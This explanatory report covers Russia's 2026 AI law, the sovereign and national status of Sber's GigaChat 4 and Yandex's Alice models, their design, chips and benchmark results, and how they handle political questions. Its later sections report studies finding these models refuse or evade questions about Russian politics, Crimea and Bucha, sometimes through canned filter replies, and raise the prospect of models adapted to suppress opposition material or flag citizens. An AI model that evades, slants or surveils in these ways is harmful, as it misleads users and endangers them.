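| 1 September 2026 | The law's general provisions enter into force |
| 1 March 2027 | The rules on sovereign and national models, copyright and content labels take effect |
| 1 September 2032 | The transition period ends for models already in use on 1 March 2027 |

The last date weakens the power to reserve uses, because a ministry that runs an open Chinese model by 1 March 2027 could keep it for another five and a half years, as long as it stores and processes the data in Russia.

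Special status may also bring Sber and Yandex more regulatory scrutiny. Firm.One warns that few companies can afford to develop such models, and that the antitrust authority could treat those that do as dominant, especially where the government has excluded their rivals. The law bars dominant companies from unreasonably refusing access to data or imposing discriminatory terms. A separate draft amendment would make AI a "strategic activity", so foreign investors would need government approval for deals. Firm.One thinks the amendment's wording is broad enough to cover companies that merely use AI in their products.

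### Which model belongs in which class

In June 2026 an anonymous source in the IT industry told RBC that Sber's model met the criteria for a sovereign model and Yandex's met those for a national one. The claim spread widely, and both Meduza and Antipov repeated it. But it is one person's opinion, given before parliament had passed the bill or the ministry had drafted the detailed rules. Both companies now appear to meet the ownership test, so whether the claim is right depends on how each built its model.

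No official recognition has followed. Shadaev said on 26 November 2026 that the state would begin assigning the statuses on 1 March 2027, and that he expected the first candidates within two or three months. Prime's *Russia Will Have Several Sovereign AI Models* (2026) quotes him as confident that several suppliers would have sovereign models. Asked how many, he replied that at least two would be good. Tserkovny's headline forecast that Russia would register at least two in the spring, which is firmer than his quoted answer. If RBC's source is right, Sber would supply one, and the second would have to come from another company or from a Yandex model that meets the stricter test. Shadaev expects more national models than sovereign ones.

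Putin addressed AI Journey on the same day and said that Russia must train its models on Russian values, because otherwise AI would suggest foreign ones to millions of people. Kommersant's *Putin Called for Training AI Models on Russian Values* (2026) reports that he asked public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for this purpose, and called the issue a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking". In 2023 he had complained that foreign models ignored Russian culture, but by 2026 he was at least as worried about what models teach their users.

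He also proposed that every mobile operating system in Russia let people choose an AI model, with a Russian one among the options, instead of giving them a single preset system, according to Mamrov's Vesti report, *Putin Proposed a Choice of AI Models on Smartphones* (2026). Yandex has gained from such a measure before. Under a 2017 settlement with Russia's antitrust authority, Google offered Android users in Russia a choice of search engine, and Yandex's share of searches on those phones rose. A choice screen for AI would keep foreign models available and show GigaChat and Alice AI, as Yandex now calls its newer models, to people who might never have looked for them. It is still only a proposal, one of four requests for supporting Russian models listed in Xinhua's *Putin: Russia Needs to Update Its AI Strategy to 2036* (2026). The others are digitising reliable data, speeding up adoption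 and using AI more widely in research.

### Selling sovereign AI abroad

Putin offered Russia's help with AI to the "Global South and East" at AI Journey in December 2024, including models in languages other than Russian. He said the algorithms should respect each civilisation's history and traditions. The conference also launched an alliance of AI associations from the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The 2026 AI law made promoting Russian AI abroad one of its aims and lets developers who receive state support export their models.

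Sber had begun looking for customers before the law passed. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, its first deputy chief executive, told Reuters that the bank was mainly targeting Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, where some countries want their own AI but lack the money to develop it. According to the Atlantic Council article, he acknowledged that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign models, but said they would cost less and customers could adapt them to local needs. That could be a reasonable trade-off for a government that mainly wants to summarise documents in its own language.

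The Atlantic Council article raises the question of whether a buyer would get a copy of the model to run and change on its own computers, or only access to a service in Russia. If the buyer only had access, the Russian supplier could control updates and content filters and might suspend the service, and Russian surveillance laws could reach the buyer's data. The article concludes that "sovereign AI" could shift a country's technological dependence without ending it. A local copy would reduce these risks, though the buyer might still rely on Sber for security updates and technical support.

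The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is not a neutral observer of Russian foreign policy, and most of these objections apply equally to an American or Chinese supplier. But they also resemble Putin's objections to foreign AI. A model with sovereign status will have passed a check against Russian values, and a government in Africa or Asia could reasonably worry about importing a Russian worldview with it. According to the article, an authoritarian buyer could also have a model adapted to suppress opposition material or flag citizens who ask sensitive questions.

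## How independent the models are and how they answer political questions

Sber appears to have trained GigaChat's current models itself, using some methods published in China and running them on American-designed chips. Yandex seems to have built its main model from another developer's open weights, the published numerical values of a trained model. A 2025 study found that both companies' models refused to answer political questions unusually often, most of all in Russian.

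### Design and weights

*GigaChat Family* (2025), by Sber's GigaChat Team, describes the design of the team's newer models, which is called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model passes each token through all of its parameters. In a mixture of experts, many layers instead contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score and adds the results. The router is trained along with the experts, so nobody decides in advance which expert handles which kind of text.

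GigaChat 4, which Sber released on 26 November 2026, has 708 billion parameters. According to Antipov's *Sber Released an AI Monster with 708 Billion Parameters* (2026), each of its specialised layers chooses eight of 256 experts and adds a shared expert that processes every token. For a token x, the layer's output is therefore

S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + … + g₈E₈(x),

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts and g₁ to g₈ are the router's scores. About 41 billion parameters, just under 6%, work on any one token. This saves calculation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

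Sber says on its page *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* that it trained the previous generation of models "from scratch, without relying on foreign base weights". For GigaChat 4 it published the finished weights, the base model and intermediate versions saved during training. Outsiders can compare these with foreign models to look for copied weights, but they would need the training data to repeat the training. Sber raised its target for training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Besides Russian and English, the text includes Chinese, Arabic and the languages of Russia's other peoples, which Putin had asked for in 2023.

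GigaChat 4's design draws more on Chinese work than Sber's publicity suggests. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, calls the architecture "proprietary", with "linear attention". Antipov identifies the attention method as DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The standard method compares every pair, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, and GigaChat 4's limit of 1,048,576 tokens would give about 550 billion pairs. DeepSeek's method picks the most relevant earlier tokens in a first pass that takes little compute, then does the full calculation only for those. If it picks a fixed number k for each of n tokens, the full calculation covers n × k pairs and grows in proportion to the text's length, which may be what Sber means by "linear".

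GigaChat also arranges its experts like DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which chose eight of 256 experts and added a shared one. AI developers routinely borrow published methods, and doing so does not make GigaChat a copy of DeepSeek. But "proprietary" overstates the originality of a design with such close Chinese precedents.

LLM Reference's *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, an entry in a model directory, reports that Yandex started Alice AI LLM from open-source weights and then ran full pretraining and fine-tuning on its own data. The entry does not name the original model, but its size suggests it may be Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. According to CNews' *Yandex Released a Powerful Sovereign AI* (2026), Alice AI LLM has three times as many parameters as a newer 80-billion-parameter Yandex model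 and seven times as many active ones, which works out to roughly 240 billion and 21 billion. However, these ratios are rounded, and unrelated models can be of similar size.

The newer model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, came out in September 2026 and uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Yandex told CNews that it had built the model from scratch without third-party foreign components. Darth Sahara (2026) adds in *Yandex Opened an 80-Billion-Parameter Language Model Trained from Scratch* that Yandex used its own data and did not start from anyone else's weights. The model is still an experiment, which Yandex is using to test design choices for a future reasoning model that will run Alice's more independent functions, according to Open Systems' *Yandex Published Its New AI Model* (2026).

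### Chips

Although GigaChat's weights are independent, the model still relies on foreign hardware. Sber's example setup for running GigaChat 4 uses two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, giving each server 640 gigabytes. The weights alone take up about 708 gigabytes, even in a compact number format that uses one byte per parameter, so they don't fit on one server. A smaller version with 37 billion parameters fits on a single H100.

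Training takes far more hardware. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for GigaChat 4 means 6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion, or about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Two thousand H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about ten weeks. Sber may have used other chips or a different number, but Russia makes nothing comparable, so the bank must have had a large stock of foreign ones. Experts put the model's development cost at 4–6 billion roubles (about $49–73 million at the late-November exchange rate), according to Vedomosti's *Sber to Present the Largest Russian Language Model* (2026).

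GPUs, the chips that run AI, are hard for Russian buyers to get. Sanctions had already reduced imports of computer parts by August 2022. That month, the US government required Nvidia to obtain a licence before exporting A100 or H100 chips to Russia. The topics listed for Tserkovny's November 2026 report on the digital development minister's remarks include a "GPU shortage" and a lag of "6–8 months", apparently behind the leading foreign models.

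Sber was looking for Chinese chips in 2026. These would reduce its exposure to American export controls but make it dependent on Chinese government decisions and Chinese chip production. Its engineers would also have to adapt software written mainly for Nvidia chips.

Foreign software is a smaller risk than foreign chips, which Sber cannot copy. GigaChat 4 runs on SGLang and vLLM, open-source tools that began with researchers at American universities. Sber can keep and modify its copies of these tools even if relations worsen.

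GigaChat 4's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the flagship model, but US sanctions on Sber restrict who can do so in practice (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*).

### The models under the 2026 law

Officials have not yet assessed any model for sovereign or national status, but the public evidence allows a provisional answer.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | Alice AI LLM | Alice AI Foundation LLM |
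|---|---|---|---|
| At least one billion parameters | Yes, 708 billion | Yes, about 240 billion | Yes, 80 billion |
| Developer under Russian control | Yes, majority state-owned | Apparently | Apparently |
| Developer can repeat all training | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Foreign components | Chinese methods, but no sign of foreign weights | Open weights of unnamed origin | None, according to Yandex |
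| Russian-owned data centre in Russia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Compliance with law and traditional values | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | Not yet examined |
| Likely class | Sovereign | National | Sovereign, if Yandex applies |

The result depends mostly on reproducibility, which only sovereign status requires. Sber can presumably repeat GigaChat 4's training from random weights, given its data and enough chips. Yandex could repeat its own work on Alice AI LLM, but it would be starting from weights that someone else had trained. Yandex might argue that having a copy of those weights is enough. The law's reference to initial coefficients makes that argument harder to make, though the government has not yet settled the detailed rules.

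GigaChat 4's use of DeepSeek's attention method should not disqualify it. The method is published, so Sber can implement it independently and DeepSeek cannot withdraw it. If officials treated foreign ideas as foreign components, almost no modern language model would qualify.

This reading supports the anonymous forecast of June 2026 that Sber's model would be sovereign and Yandex's national. But Yandex's September release makes that forecast less certain. If the company bases its planned reasoning model on weights it has trained from scratch, it could apply for sovereign status and supply the second model that the ministry hopes to register.

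### How good the models are

GigaChat 4 is much better than its predecessor at programming. The scores below are percentages that Antipov takes from Sber's technical report. A dash means he does not give a result.

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek 4.1 | GLM-5.3 | Mistral 4 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.70 | 80.89 | – | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 30.30 | 71.26 | 61.80 | 71.67 | 77.78 |
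| HLE | – | 23.91 | 43.42 | – | – |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks through a computer's command line, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of very hard academic questions. On Terminal-Bench, GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek, nearly matched the Chinese model GLM and trailed France's Mistral. On HLE, its score was little more than half of DeepSeek's.

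All three rivals are open-weight models, so the table places GigaChat 4 among good open systems but omits the stronger closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Small differences in these scores mean little, because the software around a model and the number of attempts allowed can change a result. Sber's page for the earlier model, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, lists 42.6 on SWE-bench, while the November comparison gives it 64.70. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different tools. Sber's page also compares base models on eleven general tests. GigaChat 3.5 averaged 72.3, while the listed scores of two DeepSeek models average 71.9 and 71.5. GigaChat did better on a hard multi-subject exam and worse on a reading test that requires arithmetic.

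Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argued in June 2025 that GigaChat's scores showed the frontier was still a contest between the United States and China. It added that if GigaChat was typical of Russian models, Russia would struggle to compete even with small open-weight systems. Clark works for a competitor, but the first claim still holds. GigaChat 4's Terminal-Bench result is evidence against the second, at least for large open models.

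Sber's representatives told CNews, for *Sberbank Presented GigaChat 4* (2026), that a Russian model could now plan and carry out long tasks using files, code and other tools, as leading foreign models already could. ITWeb describes GigaChat 4 working in the background for several hours and completing more than a hundred steps. In one demonstration, it adapted the classic Mario game to run on a Mac, using only the cartridge file and no source code. These abilities are useful to customers anywhere, so "niche domestic product" is no longer a fair description of the model itself, although sanctions may keep most of its customers in Russia.

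Demand at home is uncertain too. Antipov's *Russian AI by Obligation* (2026), about the ministry's plan to require Russian models in four fields, acknowledges that foreign AI is sometimes better. The next day, the news site Life.ru, which the ministry helps fund, illustrated its article *Ministry Sets Requirements for AI Models* (2026) with an image its editors had made in ChatGPT.

Results in Russian are harder to compare. MERA, a Russian-language benchmark, includes quiz questions, school-leaving exams and tests on agriculture. It has an entry for GigaChat 3, but Antipov's report on GigaChat 4 gives no Russian-language scores.

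Yandex has published two tests of knowledge that matters to Russian speakers. One, WikiWebFacts, covers dates, events, definitions and people. CNews reports that Alice AI Foundation LLM beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash on factual questions and roughly equalled Alice AI LLM. As with the Gamayun proverb test, the developer created both the test and the winning model. Still, this is the closest either company has come to measuring what Putin complained about in 2023, and the result suggests that a smaller model trained on good Russian data can answer questions about Russia better than a larger foreign one.

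### What the models refuse to discuss

The best evidence on political answers comes from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Ghent University in Belgium, examined how 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel described 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures. They count Google's Gemini twice, once with most safety filters off and once with the default filters on. They simply asked each model to tell them about each person by name, in every official UN language that the model supported.

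Another language model compared the 156,486 answers with Wikipedia and marked each as broadly correct, wrong or a refusal. About 5,200 (3.3%) were refusals, which included error messages, stock replies and refusals in the model's own words. The researchers call all of these "hard censorship", but they use "censorship" loosely and don't assume the refusals were intentional.

GigaChat and YandexGPT refused to answer unusually often. Both refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, and YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Among the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Among the Western models, Gemini with its default filters refused most, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries, followed by Mistral. Claude and GPT-4o refused somewhat more often in Chinese. The researchers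 found no other group of models that, like the Russian ones, clearly refused more often in its main home language.

GigaChat and YandexGPT often repeated refusals word for word, which suggests that a separate filter replaced the model's answer with a prepared text. YandexGPT also wrote many refusals of its own. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, it replied that many websites had information on the subject, and it linked to Yandex's search page.

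Failure to recognise names is a poor explanation for the overall pattern of refusals, since a Russian model should be best at recognising Russian-born politicians and should work best in Russian. It may still explain some refusals, because Noels and colleagues tested YandexGPT 4 Lite, which probably recognised fewer names than Yandex's best model.

The study also measured soft censorship, meaning answers that leave out something important. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out something, such as a crime someone had committed, that at least 80% of models mentioned. YandexGPT, Claude and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had relatively high omission rates in English. They also gave the shortest answers, less than half the length of GigaChat's, so brevity may account for part of the difference. Because most of the models tested were Western, the method may overstate omissions by Russian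 and Chinese models. When GigaChat did answer, its answers were about as complete as those of its peers.

These results are for models from late 2024, and GigaChat 4 may behave differently. There is little newer evidence. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, written after the Duma passed the AI law in July 2026, reports that both Russian models consistently evade questions about the status of Crimea and the killings of civilians in Bucha by changing the subject or replying vaguely. The centre is a Ukrainian advocacy group and does not give the questions, the number of attempts or the versions tested. Its account is consistent with the Ghent findings but includes no measurements.

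*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six American and Chinese models, including Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, on another sensitive subject. The models refused to discuss restricted books in only 0.07% of 40,800 tests, and usually added warnings instead. The study did not test a Russian model, and questions about books are not equivalent to questions about politicians, but it does show that developers can have models answer sensitive questions with warnings rather than refuse.

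### Why the refusals please almost nobody

In the stock message GigaChat has shown on sensitive subjects, Sber says that language models have no opinions and only generalise from public information, so it may limit some conversations to avoid errors and misinterpretation. The risk of error is real, but it applies equally to questions about medicine or tax, so it does not explain why refusals cluster around Russian politics.

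Legal risk probably explains more of the refusals. Since March 2022 Russia has punished the spread of what it considers false information about its armed forces. A developer could get into legal trouble if its chatbot described the evidence on Bucha accurately, and would lose credibility with many users if the chatbot repeated the official denial, so refusing to answer is the safest commercial choice.

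According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center, former president Dmitry Medvedev and the head of Russia's Human Rights Council accused the domestic models of liberal bias and a lack of patriotism. Nationalists object that the models' answers do not state plainly that the occupied regions belong to Russia or give the "correct" view of historical figures. The centre claims that this pressure forces the companies to keep adjusting their models, but offers no evidence of specific changes.

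Putin's original complaint was that foreign systems behaved as if Russian culture did not exist. GigaChat leaves a similar gap when it refuses to discuss Russian-born politicians in Russian. But political figures are only a small part of Russian culture, and nothing in the Ghent study suggests that GigaChat refuses to discuss Pushkin or Tchaikovsky. Officials dislike the refusals because they do not convey the state's preferred view to users. The refusals do serve the narrower aim of keeping a domestic service from producing statements the state forbids.

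The planned check against traditional values could lead developers to replace some refusals with approved answers, as the models' patriotic critics want. Users would find the approved answers harder to recognise, because they can see from a refusal that something is missing.

Some refusals are hard to connect with Russian culture. Noels and colleagues found that the Russian models also tended to refuse questions about Chinese political figures at higher rates.
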